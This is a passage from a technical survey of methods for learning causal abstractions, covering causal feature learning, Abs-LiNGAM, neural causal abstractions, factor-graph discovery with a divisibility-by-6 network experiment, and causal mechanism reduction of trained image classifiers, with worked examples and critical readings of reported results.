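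The researchers trained a neural network to predict the temperature map from the wind map, then clustered the predictions to group the wind maps into four states. For each temperature map, they measured how close its neighbours were within each wind state, which indicates how common such a map is under that state. Clustering these measurements gave four temperature states. The procedure compares average temperature maps instead of whole distributions, so it would not distinguish two wind patterns that lead to the same average but a different spread.

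In one of the temperature states, about three quarters of the weeks were warm enough to meet the usual threshold for El Niño, although the method had no information about past El Niño events. This state occurred only when winds at the equator were unusually westerly, and then in about a quarter of the weeks. Ordinary clustering of the same data did not identify El Niño as precisely, even with up to 16 clusters. When the researchers shuffled the maps in time, the temperature probabilities were nearly the same for all four wind states, as expected when wind and temperature are unrelated.

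None of this involved an intervention, so the experiments in step 2 have not been done. The sea also affects the wind, and the theorem does not cover such feedback. Chalupka and colleagues therefore do not draw a causal conclusion, and they suggest running the experiments in a detailed climate model.

Another objection is that equal effects may be the wrong criterion for merging. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, argue that the method's choices about which states to merge sometimes conflict with practical considerations. For instance, it would separate two drugs with recovery rates of 65.0% and 65.1%, a difference few patients would care about. It would merge two drugs with identical rates even if one cost a hundred times as much. Their alternative takes the user's aims into account. The high-level variables must also have finitely many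 states, so a researcher has to divide continuous quantities into bins. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) makes this assumption explicit.

### Abs-LiNGAM: a few records from both levels

Sometimes researchers already have a few high-level measurements. Sensors may produce readings all day, for example, while an expert rates only some of the situations they record. Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, designed Abs-LiNGAM for this situation. Its inputs are a large set of low-level records and a much smaller set that contains both low-level and high-level values. It then proceeds as follows:

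1. Use the paired records to fit each high-level variable as a weighted sum of low-level variables, by least squares. Set tiny weights to zero.
2. Apply these weights to all the low-level records, which produces a large high-level dataset.
3. Learn the high-level causal model from that dataset.
4. If the high-level model has no path from Y₁ to Y₂, rule out every path from the low-level variables behind Y₁ to those behind Y₂.
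5. Learn the low-level causal model from the remaining possibilities.

If Y₁ and Y₂ each summarise 50 low-level variables, step 4 rules out 2,500 possible paths at once.

Steps 3 and 5 use an existing algorithm, DirectLiNGAM, which can infer the direction of causation without interventions because the noise is not Gaussian. Suppose X and N are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2, and its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. The size of the error depends on Y, which shows that Y is not the cause. With Gaussian variables, the errors would be independent in both directions, and the data would fit both directions equally well.

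The method also assumes that both models and the map are linear, that there are no hidden common causes, and that effects along different paths don't cancel out. Under these assumptions, Massidda and colleagues prove that a strong abstraction is always constructive, so each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables. They also derive an exact condition on the weights. Each low-level variable's effect on the next high-level variable must be proportional to its weight in the high-level variable it belongs to.

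For example, let Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃ + X₄, and suppose raising Y₁ by 1 should raise Y₂ by 1. Raising X₁ by 1 while holding X₂ fixed must then add exactly 1 to X₃ + X₄, and so must raising X₂ by 1 while holding X₁ fixed. The increase can be distributed differently in each case: raising X₁ could add 1 to X₃ alone, while raising X₂ could add ½ to each of X₃ and X₄. But if raising X₂ by 1 added 2 to X₃ + X₄, the effect of raising Y₁ would depend on whether X₁ or X₂ had changed. LDL − HDL meets the same condition, but total cholesterol does not.

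In simulations, Abs-LiNGAM was substantially faster than running DirectLiNGAM on the low-level data alone. With too few paired records, it ruled out paths that existed and recovered the wrong model. It matched the slower method's accuracy once the number of paired records approached the number of low-level variables, which makes sense because the least-squares fit has one unknown weight per low-level variable. Massidda and colleagues generated every low-level model from a high-level one, so an exact linear abstraction always existed, and the simulations don't show how the method behaves without one.

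### Neural causal abstractions: a known grouping

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, start from a grouping of the variables and of their values. In one of their examples, researchers record the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrates, fat and protein, and the customer's body mass index. The high-level model leaves out the restaurant and combines the three nutrients into calories:

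calories = 4 × carbohydrates + 9 × fat + 4 × protein

A dish with only 90 grams of carbohydrates and one with only 40 grams of fat both get the value 360. The grouping also has to avoid loops. Putting the dish and body mass index into one group would make that group both a cause and an effect of calories.

Besides the grouping, the researcher supplies low-level data and a high-level causal graph that also marks where hidden common causes may exist. The method translates the data into high-level values and trains a neural causal model on them. In this model, a separate small neural network computes each high-level variable from its causes and some random numbers. Variables with a hidden common cause share a random number. Once the model reproduces the translated data, the researcher can predict the effect of an intervention by replacing one of the small networks with a constant.

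A model that fits the data well can still make wrong predictions. Suppose the data record only which drug each patient took and whether they recovered, and the graph allows a hidden common cause. A quarter of all patients took A and recovered. The half who took B might all have recovered on A, or none of them might have, so the recovery rate if everyone took A could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Models that fit the data perfectly can predict any rate in that range. One way to detect this ambiguity is to train two models on the same data, one to make the predicted rate as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible, and compare their predictions. If the data also include severity and the graph has no other common cause, the only possible answer is the true rate of 35%.

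The grouping needs its own justification. If 360 calories of fat raise body mass index more than 360 calories of carbohydrates, calories fail as a high-level variable for the same reason as total cholesterol. Training on the translated data can't reveal this, because the translation has removed the difference between the two dishes. When no grouping of values is available, Xia and Bareinboim present a variant that learns a compressed representation of each variable. They test the approach on data that include images.

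### Targeted reduction: a known outcome and a simulator

Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2024), in *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, look for a small set of high-level causes that explain a chosen outcome of a simulation. The researcher supplies the simulator and the outcome, and the method learns the causes. The researcher can run as many interventions as needed in the simulator. These are shift interventions, which add a constant to a variable instead of fixing its value, so the variable still responds to its own causes.

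The method learns three things together: how to compute the high-level cause from the low-level variables, how to translate each low-level shift into a shift of that cause, and how the cause affects the outcome. It adjusts them to minimise

average over shifts i of difference( translated results of i in L, results of ω(i) in H )

This turns the earlier requirement that two routes agree into a training objective. The objective measures the difference between probability distributions because the simulations contain noise.

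In the cholesterol example, raising LDL by 10 and raising HDL by 10 change risk in opposite directions. A model based on total cholesterol is wrong by at least 10 on average over these two shifts, while one based on LDL − HDL predicts both correctly, so the objective selects the difference. The researcher only has to name risk as the outcome, and the method learns the cholesterol variable from the simulated shifts.

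Kekić and colleagues prove that the solution is identifiable for continuous variables under shift interventions, given further assumptions about the models. They test the method on toy models and simulated mechanical systems. As Massidda and colleagues point out, the method takes the high-level graph as given, with arrows from the learned causes to the outcome. It therefore can't discover that the outcome affects its supposed causes.

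### Maps between two models, and models of parts

Other methods take both levels as given and learn only the map between them. The search is large even for small models. There are 14 ways to reduce a variable with four values to one with two, so three such variables allow 14³, or 2,744, combinations. The maps also can't be chosen separately, because whether the two models agree about an intervention's effect depends on the maps for both the cause and the effect. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (Zennaro et al., 2023) therefore learns all the maps together by gradient descent, assuming that both causal models are fully known.

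Later methods do not need the full models. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis et al., 2024) instead uses their graphs and data from matched interventions at both levels. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (D'Acunto et al., 2025) uses neither the models nor interventions. It looks for a linear map that turns the low-level distribution into the high-level one, with varying amounts of prior knowledge about which variables correspond. Matching distributions without interventions is a much weaker test, as the drug example shows, so this method relies more heavily on its assumptions about the map.

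All three methods match one low-level model to one complete high-level model. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) drops the requirement that the low-level model cover every high-level variable. In its example, the goal is a model of predators, human hunting, deer and squirrels. One existing model covers hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. Each covers three of the four high-level variables once wolves and eagles are grouped as "predators" and the two species of deer as "deer".

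Schooltink and Zennaro define when such a partial map is consistent and use it to combine datasets recorded at different levels of detail. The datasets must share some variables, here deer and squirrels, because otherwise we can't learn from them how the variables in one relate to those in the other. Even with shared variables, several joint models may fit the data.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the method produces | Where researchers applied it |
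|---|---|---|---|
| Causal feature learning | Low-level causes, a target or low-level effects, and a few experiments | Groups of states that form the variables | Artificial images, digits judged by people, climate data |
| Abs-LiNGAM | Low-level records, some with high-level values | The map and both causal models | Simulated linear models |
| Neural causal abstractions | Low-level data, a grouping and a high-level graph | High-level mechanisms | Data including images |
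| Targeted reduction | A simulator and an outcome | High-level causes, the map and their effect on the outcome | Toy and mechanical simulations |
| Zennaro and colleagues | Both models in full | The map | Synthetic data, battery manufacturing |
| Felekis and colleagues | Both graphs and data from matched interventions | The map | Synthetic and real-world data |
| D'Acunto and colleagues | Data from both levels and partial knowledge of the map | A linear map | Synthetic data, brain recordings |
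| Multi-level embeddings | Several partial models and their maps to shared variables | A combined high-level description | Ecosystem example, merging datasets |

### From scientific data to trained networks

None of these applications is meant to explain a trained neural network. They use networks only as tools, for instance to predict temperature maps or to represent high-level mechanisms. But causal feature learning would be easy to apply to the small maximum-finding network, whose output is Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃). If an experimenter sets the pair (Y₁, Y₂) to (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0), the output is the same for any given Y₃, so causal feature learning merges the three states. The resulting high-level variable is Y₁ + Y₂, the gap between the inputs. The method also merges (4, 0) with (0, 4), so the variable correctly leaves out which input is larger.

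An experimenter can set any activation in a network, which removes the confounding that limits the climate study. The requirement of exactly equal effects is a bigger obstacle. In a large language model, almost any two activation vectors give slightly different probabilities for the next word, so this requirement would allow hardly any of them to be merged. Chalupka and colleagues note that exact high-level variables exist only in a measure-zero set of systems, and they expect real ones to satisfy the definition only approximately. Eberhardt suggests making the effect coarser and then merging the causes again. For a language model, that could mean recording only the most probable next word. The learned variable would then omit anything that changes the probabilities without changing which word is most probable.

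## Learning a high-level model from low-level data alone

Saulus and colleagues want to learn the whole high-level model from low-level measurements. They give the example of a neural network that predicts how proteins fold, which may rely on intermediate quantities that no biologist has named. Nobody could write down a candidate algorithm for such a network or label some of its states with high-level values. Massidda and colleagues still described learning the whole model this way as an open problem in 2024.

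The main difficulty is that too many high-level models fit. A model whose only variable is always 0 passes every test, because both routes to a high-level result end at 0 whatever the intervention. *Unsupervised Causal Abstraction* (Zhu, Mejia and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two training losses. One measures the disagreement between the two routes. The other favours high-level variables that capture as much of the variation in the low-level ones as possible, like principal component analysis. A constant captures no variation, so the second loss rules it out. The method assumes linear models, linear maps and shift interventions, and each low-level variable can belong to at most one high-level variable. Saulus and colleagues drop these restrictions and instead narrow down the possible models with an assumption about the low-level causal graph.

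### Variables that interact through a few factors

The assumption comes from genetics, where genes often work in groups that respond to the same regulators and act on the same targets. In *Large-Scale Differentiable Causal Discovery of Factor Graphs*, Lopez, Hütter and colleagues (2022) model this with a graph in which low-level variables affect each other only through one of a small number of hidden factors.

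For example, let X₁, X₂ and X₃ vary independently, and let two factors connect them to three other variables:

- Z₁ = X₁ + X₂
- Z₂ = X₂ + X₃
- X₄ = 2Z₁
- X₅ = Z₁ + Z₂
- X₆ = 3Z₂

If the first three variables are 1, 2 and 3, the factors are 3 and 5, and the last three variables are 6, 8 and 15. The low-level variables may also include random noise, but each factor must be an exact function of its inputs. X₂ is an input to both factors and X₅ depends on both, so this is not a constructive abstraction, which would require a separate group of low-level variables for each factor.

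Someone who measured only the six X variables could at best find out which of them affect which others:

| | Affects X₄ | Affects X₅ | Affects X₆ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | yes | yes | no |
| X₂ | yes | yes | yes |
| X₃ | no | yes | yes |

The smallest number of factors that can produce such a table is its Boolean rank, which is 2 here. Lopez and colleagues prove that adding or removing a single arrow in a large random factor graph almost always raises this rank. Random errors in an estimated graph would therefore usually increase the number of factors it needs, so searching only among graphs with few factors may help filter out such errors.

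Lopez and colleagues themselves aimed to learn the low-level graph. In one test, they used measurements of 1,000 genes in melanoma cells, taken after experiments that each targeted one of 249 genes. A model with 20 factors predicted the effects of experiments left out of training better than earlier methods did. Its graph had 196,303 arrows between genes, all described by about 6,200 connections between genes and factors. Lopez and colleagues used the factors mainly to make the search manageable, whereas Saulus and colleagues treat them as the high-level model.

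### Why the factors form an abstraction

Leaving out the factors gives a low-level model, and leaving out the X variables gives a high-level one. Adding a third factor, Z₃ = X₄ + X₆, which drives a further variable X₇, shows how the two models relate. In the high-level model, the mechanism for Z₃ is 2Z₁ + 3Z₂, which gives 6 + 15 = 21 with the values above.

Suppose an experimenter sets X₄ to 10. In the low-level model, X₆ is still 15, and translating the result to the high-level model gives Z₃ = 10 + 15 = 25. The translated intervention replaces only the part of Z₃'s mechanism that came from X₄, so the mechanism becomes 10 + 3Z₂, which also equals 25.

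Saulus and colleagues prove that the two routes agree in this way for every hard intervention on the low-level variables and every distribution of outside conditions, so the high-level model is a uniform transformation of the low-level one. They take the factors in causal order and show that if the routes agree on all the earlier factors, they also agree on the next one, because both compute it with the same mechanisms. Beckers and Halpern's objection to freely chosen intervention maps is weaker here because the factor model's mechanisms determine the map.

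The theorem guarantees less about controlling a factor directly. Fixing X₁ and X₂ holds Z₁ constant, but it usually also changes Z₂, because the two factors share X₂. Strong abstraction would require a low-level intervention that sets Z₁ and leaves everything else unchanged, but such an intervention may not exist.

### Reading the factors from the graph

The theorem also assumes a known factor model, so Saulus and colleagues still have to show that one can be learned from data. The first step is to recover the graph of the X variables. Several graphs often fit the same data equally well, but two independent causes of a common effect can be detected because they become dependent once the effect is known. For example, X₁ and X₂ are independent, but if X₄ is 6, they must add up to 3, so X₁ determines X₂. Factors with several inputs produce many such patterns, and Lopez and colleagues prove that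 these patterns identify a random factor graph with high probability. Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has at least two inputs, that there are no hidden common causes, and that effects don't cancel out. In a neural network, the order of the layers already gives the direction of every arrow.

The second step is to recover the factors from the graph. Saulus and colleagues assume that every factor has an in-anchor, which is a variable that feeds that factor and no other, and an out-anchor, which is a variable that depends on that factor and no other. In the example, the in-anchors are X₁ and X₃, and the out-anchors are X₄ and X₆.

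An in-anchor affects exactly the variables that its factor drives. The row for X₁ in the table therefore lists the outputs of Z₁, which are X₄ and X₅, and the row for X₃ lists the outputs of Z₂. The row for X₂ combines the two. This gives a way to find the factors without knowing the anchors beforehand:

1. Find the minimal rows, meaning those that list at least one effect and don't contain a smaller such row. These are the rows for X₁ and X₃, and each lists the outputs of one factor.
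2. Find the minimal columns in the same way. These are the columns for X₄, with the causes X₁ and X₂, and X₆, with the causes X₂ and X₃. Each lists the inputs of one factor.
3. Pair a row with a column if the row's variable affects the column's variable. X₁ affects X₄ but not X₆, so X₁ goes with X₄, and X₃ goes with X₆.

In the result, one factor connects X₁ and X₂ to X₄ and X₅, and another connects X₂ and X₃ to X₅ and X₆. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has both kinds of anchor, these connections are unique except for the numbering of the factors.

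### When an anchor is missing

Suppose X₁ also feeds Z₂, so that Z₁ has no in-anchor. X₁ and X₂ now both affect X₄, X₅ and X₆, while X₃ still affects only X₅ and X₆. The only minimal row is the one for X₃, and at least two sets of factors produce the same graph:

| | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Original | X₁, X₂ → X₄, X₅ | X₁, X₂, X₃ → X₅, X₆ |
| Alternative | X₁, X₂ → X₄ | X₁, X₂, X₃ → X₅, X₆ |

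The graph no longer shows whether the first factor affects X₅. The measured values might fit one version better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A method that requires anchors would have to reject both versions, because the first factor has no in-anchor in either, so it would return a graph with at least one error.

Saulus and colleagues consider anchors plausible in large systems, since biologists use marker genes specific to one cell type and some brain regions have specialised functions. They expect that some neurons in a large artificial network likewise contribute to only one concept, even if most contribute to many. Anchors are a weaker requirement than separate groups, but trained networks may still lack them. In the earlier network whose axes had to be turned by 20°, both hidden neurons carried a mixture of the two inputs, so neither could be an out-anchor for either input.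 The method doesn't learn an alignment map that would undo such a mixture. Saulus and colleagues also examine a condition that requires anchors on only one side, but have not yet proved a full uniqueness theorem for it.

Other researchers use interventions to narrow down the possible high-level models. *On the Identifiability of Causal Abstractions* (2025) considers pairs of observations taken before and after an unknown intervention on some of the hidden variables. Earlier work had required interventions on each hidden variable alone. For cases where only coarser interventions are available, the paper shows how to calculate how coarse a model can be identified from the data. Madaleno, Misra and Markham (2026), in *Coarsening Causal DAG Models*, present an algorithm that learns an abstract causal graph when the researcher doesn't know which variables the interventions targeted. They tested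 it on data that included measurements of light intensity and polarization from a controlled physical system.

### What the data leave open about the values

A factor's connections do not determine its values. Z₁ could be X₁ + X₂, with X₄ = 2Z₁, or it could be (X₁ + X₂)³, with X₄ = 2∛Z₁. Both versions predict the same measurements under every low-level intervention, as does any other version obtained by an invertible change of Z₁'s values. All these versions assign equal values of Z₁ to the same sets of low-level states, such as (X₁, X₂) = (1, 2) and (2, 1).

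Linear mechanisms reduce this freedom. Suppose each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and someone proposes X₁ + 2X₂ instead of X₁ + X₂. X₄ is the same for all inputs that add up to 3, but X₁ + 2X₂ takes every possible value on those inputs. X₄ would then have to be the same for every value of the proposed factor, but it varies. This argument relies on X₄ being an out-anchor, which depends on no other factor. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factor's values are then unique up to scale, sign and a constant, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The same holds if the factors' effects on the low-level variables are linear, even if the factors are not linear in their inputs.

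In *Structural Causal Bottleneck Models*, Bing, Wahl and Runge (2026) prove a similar result for summaries through which one high-dimensional variable affects another. Observational data identify these summaries up to an invertible transformation. They offer their models as an alternative to causal abstraction. According to Saulus and colleagues, the summaries are mainly useful for estimating effects in a graph that is already known.

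### The training objective

In practice, Saulus and colleagues learn the graph, the factors and the mechanisms together. For each variable and factor, the model stores the probabilities that the variable is an input of the factor, an output of it, or unconnected to it. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a graph at random from the current probabilities.
2. Compute each factor from the measured values of its inputs, with a linear function or a small neural network.
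3. Predict each low-level variable from the factors that drive it.
4. Compare the predictions with the measurements, and adjust the probabilities and mechanisms to improve them.

The objective is to maximise

average over interventions and samples of Σ log P(X | factors that drive X)

where the sum covers only the variables that the experimenter did not set. Predicting the measurements also discourages trivial factors, since a constant would predict them poorly.

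The solution must meet three constraints. The graph can't contain loops. In a neural network, this becomes the stricter rule that all of a factor's inputs lie in earlier layers than its outputs. The number of connections can't exceed a chosen share of the possible ones, which Saulus and colleagues set to 20%. Finally, every factor needs both kinds of anchor. During training, the connections are probabilities, so the method gives each variable a score for how nearly it is an in-anchor of a factor:

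score = P(feeds this factor) × product over the other factors of [1 − P(feeds that factor)]

With two factors, a variable that feeds the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2 scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72 for the first. For each factor, the variables' scores must add up to at least 0.99. The constraint for out-anchors works the same way.

Saulus and colleagues connect this objective to approximate abstraction. If no mechanism is infinitely steep, the average disagreement between the two routes stays below a bound that shrinks as the fit improves. The bound can be loose because it grows with the mechanisms' steepness and can grow with the length of the chain of factors.

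### Simulations with known factors

Saulus and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors. They generated five graphs for each setting, all with anchors, and gave the method the correct number of factors. For each graph, they trained dozens of models and kept the one that fitted separate validation data best while meeting the constraints. They matched the learned factors with the true ones and averaged the absolute correlations between them. An average of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale, sign and a constant.

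In the 13 settings where the mechanisms were linear in at least one direction, the average correlation was 0.83. This should be compared with the score for mixed factors rather than with 0. If two independent factors vary equally, their sum and their difference each have a correlation of 0.71 with both factors without isolating either. In six of the settings, Saulus and colleagues randomly mixed the true factors or the learned ones, and these mixtures scored between 0.58 and 0.70. The unmixed learned factors scored between 0.73 and 0.93 in the same settings. The method therefore separated the factors better than chance, though in some settings not by much.

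When all mechanisms were non-linear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, within the range for random mixtures. The theory predicts some drop, because an invertible change of values can lower a correlation. A measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 with 16 variables and 0.79 with 64. But other measures that should also tolerate non-linear changes did not show the same recovery, and Saulus and colleagues could not explain the discrepancy.

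The method falls short even in the easiest settings. With 16 variables, three factors, linear mechanisms and no noise, the three learned factors together predicted the true ones perfectly, but the matched correlations averaged only 0.88. The learned factors therefore contained all the right information, but some were still mixtures of the true factors. The anchors should in principle have prevented this. Since the assumptions held in these simulations, the search probably settled on a poor solution.

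Interventional data made little difference. In a linear setting with 64 variables and six factors, training on observational data alone gave 0.83, compared with 0.81 when the data also included interventions. The simulations mainly measure whether the method finds the right factors, and do not directly measure how far the two routes disagree under interventions.

### Divisibility by 6

Saulus and colleagues studied trained networks on only one task, deciding whether a number below one million is divisible by 6. People usually check whether the last digit is even and whether the sum of the digits is divisible by 3. Saulus and colleagues trained five small networks, each with three hidden layers of 32 neurons, to almost perfect accuracy. They recorded each network's 96 hidden activations in 200,000 ordinary runs. They also recorded 48,000 runs in which they overwrote one neuron with a value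 it takes on some other input.

They compared the learned factors with four concepts that the network might use, and with divisibility by 5, 7 and 11 as controls. The main score measures any dependence, linear or not, on a scale from 0 to 1. After matching factors with concepts, the average score was 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for the controls. The table shows the best score for each concept, averaged over the five networks.

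| Concept | Dependence score | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Divisible by 5 (control) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Divisible by 7 (control) | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Divisible by 11 (control) | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The average of 0.72 is hard to reconcile with these individual scores, which are a better guide. Saulus and colleagues report results for three factors, but even the scores of all four expected concepts total only 1.90, or 0.63 per factor.

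Only divisibility by 2 was clearly recovered. The result for divisibility by 6 may mostly reflect evenness, since every multiple of 6 is even. Evenness itself has a correlation of 0.45 with divisibility by 6. The best learned factor had a correlation of 0.80 with evenness, so its expected correlation with divisibility by 6 is about 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36, and the measured value was 0.37. Evenness alone could also account for about 0.45 of the 0.55 dependence score. The controls have almost no overlap with evenness, so the contrast between 0.72 and 0.07 is less impressive than it looks.

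The method recovered divisibility by 3 only weakly, though this would have been the more informative discovery because it depends on all six digits. Saulus and colleagues point out that the networks may not use the familiar procedure and might instead rely on a shortcut that works only for numbers below one million. In that case, a low score would be correct. The experiment can't distinguish a failure of the method from an unexpected algorithm without an independent way to find out what the networks do.

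The experiment also fits the theory poorly. In these networks, every neuron in one hidden layer feeds every neuron in the next. The procedure with minimal rows would therefore find two factors, one between each pair of neighbouring layers, and each would have to carry everything that one layer passes to the next. The learned model limits each factor to one number and permits about 57 of the 288 possible connections between neurons and factors. It may be a useful approximation if most of the network's connections matter little, but the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also assumes no hidden common causes, but all 32 neurons in the first layer depend on input digits that are not among the 96 variables. The variables also exclude the network's output, so no factor can represent what the network computes after its last hidden layer. This may partly explain why divisibility by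 6 was hard to find.

### The number of factors and the return of the expert

Saulus and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires the true number of factors. If the graph were known exactly and every factor had anchors, one could find this number by counting the different minimal rows. In practice, the method estimates the graph and the factors together, so the researcher must choose the number first. A wrong choice introduces error, because three factors with anchors can never exactly reproduce a graph that comes from two. For the divisibility networks, Saulus and colleagues tried two and three factors and chose between them by the fit to validation data. They leave open how the method behaves when the number is wrong.

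A larger problem is telling whether the learned factors are right. In the simulations, the evaluator knows the true factors, but the method has no access to them. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* does the same in its artificial benchmark, where the learner receives only the results of interventions and the evaluator knows how the system works. For a trained network, nobody knows the true factors. In the divisibility experiment, the researchers had to propose concepts and check whether the factors matched them, so an expert still supplied hypotheses, but after training instead of before it. For a network that predicts protein folding, nobody would know which concepts to try. The same problem applies to unsupervised methods for language models, such as the one *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) proposes for separating the concepts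 mixed together in a model's activations.

An intervention test could avoid this problem, because the learned model makes its own predictions. An experimenter could copy the activations of the neurons that feed the "even" factor from a run on an odd number into a run on a multiple of 6, and check whether later activations change as the model predicts. If the output were also one of the model's variables, the model should predict that the answer changes to "not divisible". The same test would work for a factor that nobody can name. Saulus and colleagues recommend such steering experiments as future work, but haven't yet used the learned factors to change a network's behaviour.

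## Deriving a simpler causal model from a trained network

Saulus and colleagues learned their factors from recorded activations. A researcher who also has the weights can instead simplify the network itself, which is already a causal model.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) derives a simpler causal model by replacing some units of a trained network with constants, or with affine functions (weighted sums plus a constant) of the units it keeps. The researcher chooses the layer, the number of units to keep, the type of replacement and a set of calibration inputs. The method then selects which units to replace and calculates their replacements. The kept units are the high-level variables, so the method does not learn an abstraction map.

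### Folding a unit into a bias

Each unit in the next layer first computes a weighted sum of the activations below it, plus a constant called the bias:

u = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

If unit j always has the value c, its term wⱼaⱼ is the fixed number wⱼc, which can move into the bias:

u = (sum of wᵢaᵢ over the other units) + (b + wⱼc)

Unit j no longer appears, so the researcher can delete it and its weights. The smaller network computes exactly what the original computes with unit j fixed at c, so the folding adds no error beyond that from fixing the unit.

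Take the maximum-finding network, Z = ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃), and suppose its only inputs are (3, 5) and (5, 1). The hidden units are then 0, 2 and 8 for the first input and 4, 0 and 6 for the second, and the output is 5 both times. Y₂ averages 1, and replacing it with 1 gives

Z = ½Y₁ + ½Y₃ + ½

This smaller network outputs 4.5 and 5.5, so it is off by ½ on each input.

An affine replacement for Y₂ is more accurate than the constant on these two inputs, but less accurate under the following intervention. On both inputs, Y₂ equals 2 − ½Y₁, and substituting this gives Z = ¼Y₁ + ½Y₃ + 1, which correctly outputs 5 for both. Now run the base (3, 5) with Y₁ set to 4, its value on (5, 1). The original network outputs ½(4 + 2 + 8) = 7, the network with the constant outputs 6.5, and the one with the affine replacement outputs 6. The intervention changes Y₁ alone, but the affine replacement also lowers Y₂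 when Y₁ rises, an error that checking the reduced network on ordinary inputs would miss.

### Which units to replace

Asiaee's main score for a unit is

score = variance of its activation × sum of its squared outgoing weights

For a unit in the last hidden layer, the score is the average squared change in the network's logits (the outputs that determine its answer) from replacing the unit's activation with its mean. The method removes the units with the lowest scores. In the example, Y₁ has a variance of 4 and an outgoing weight of ½, so its score is 4 × ¼ = 1. Y₂ and Y₃ each have a variance of 1 and a score of ¼.

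Variance-based pruning, an existing compression method, ranks units by variance alone, so its choice depends on an arbitrary scale. Dividing Y₁'s incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but reduces Y₁'s variance to 0.04. Variance-based pruning would then remove Y₁ first, even though removing it would cause the largest error. Y₁'s score under Asiaee's formula is still 0.04 × 25 = 1.

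Asiaee tested this on a small image classifier by rescaling its 256 last-layer units by random factors between 0.01 and 100. Each method chose 128 units to keep, once before the rescaling and once after. The overlap, meaning the units chosen both times divided by those chosen at least once, was 1.0 for Asiaee's score and 0.35 for variance-based pruning. Two random choices would overlap by about 0.33. The score's formula guarantees an overlap of 1.0, so the experiment mainly shows how badly variance-based pruning can fail. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice, since ordinary training doesn't rescale units so drastically.

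### From logit error to interchange accuracy

Asiaee also proves a link between logit error and interchange intervention accuracy, here the share of swaps after which the original and reduced networks give the same answer. Let D be the average squared logit error under these swaps, summed over all the logits. Let γ be the smallest margin by which the original network's top answer leads the runner-up after any swap. Then

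accuracy ≥ 1 − 4D/γ²

For example, suppose the margin γ is 2 and the mean squared error D is 0.05. If every logit in the reduced network is off by less than 1, the top answer's lead shrinks by less than 2, so it stays ahead. The answer can change only if some logit is off by at least 1, which makes the squared error at least 1. This can happen in at most 5% of swaps, because more would push the average above 0.05. The accuracy is therefore at least 1 − 4 × 0.05/2² = 95%.

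Real networks rarely have a comfortable margin on every swap. The more general version of the guarantee subtracts the share of swaps with small margins:

accuracy ≥ 1 − (share of swaps with a margin of at most 2ε) − D/ε²

The researcher can choose any positive ε. If a tenth of the swaps have a margin of 2 or less and D is still 0.05, setting ε = 1 guarantees only 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 85%. The error must also be measured on swaps like those in the test. The affine replacement of Y₂ shows that a small error on ordinary images isn't enough.

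### Results on image classifiers

Asiaee measured interchange accuracy directly on the small classifier, which sorts images into 10 classes, and on ResNet-56, a deeper network trained on 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of swaps on which the original and reduced networks agreed, without retraining.

| Units kept | Small classifier, Asiaee's score | Small classifier, variance | Small classifier, random | ResNet-56, Asiaee's score | ResNet-56, variance |
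|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.8 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| 50% | 67.5 | 66.6 | 53.8 | 36.9 | 36.1 |
| 25% | 48.3 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 15.9 | 15.2 |

The advantage over variance-based pruning is small, and it isn't statistically significant for the small classifier with 75% or 50% of units kept. Both methods clearly beat random selection, but agreement falls quickly as more units are removed. Affine replacements did worse than random selection here, at 38.8%, 28.2% and 21.7%. In a network for handwritten digits, they gave higher interchange accuracy than constant replacements when few units remained, but distorted the predicted probabilities more.

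The digit network also shows that a pruned network can perform the original's task very well and still be a mediocre causal abstraction of it. With half of a 512-unit layer removed, the network still recognised 98.0% of digits but agreed with the original on only 78.2% of swaps.

In a third experiment, Asiaee pruned the last block of DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, and then retrained it. The model's original accuracy was 84.6%, and every pruning method ended within 0.7 percentage points of that. Removing a random 75% of the units gave the best result, 85.3%. Because of the retraining, these results don't show that the smaller network describes the original.

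### Is a smaller network easier to understand?

A reduced network has fewer variables, but the method doesn't assign them meanings. Each kept unit may still mix several concepts, and the method applies no rotation to separate them. Keeping every unit would give a perfect score without explaining the network.

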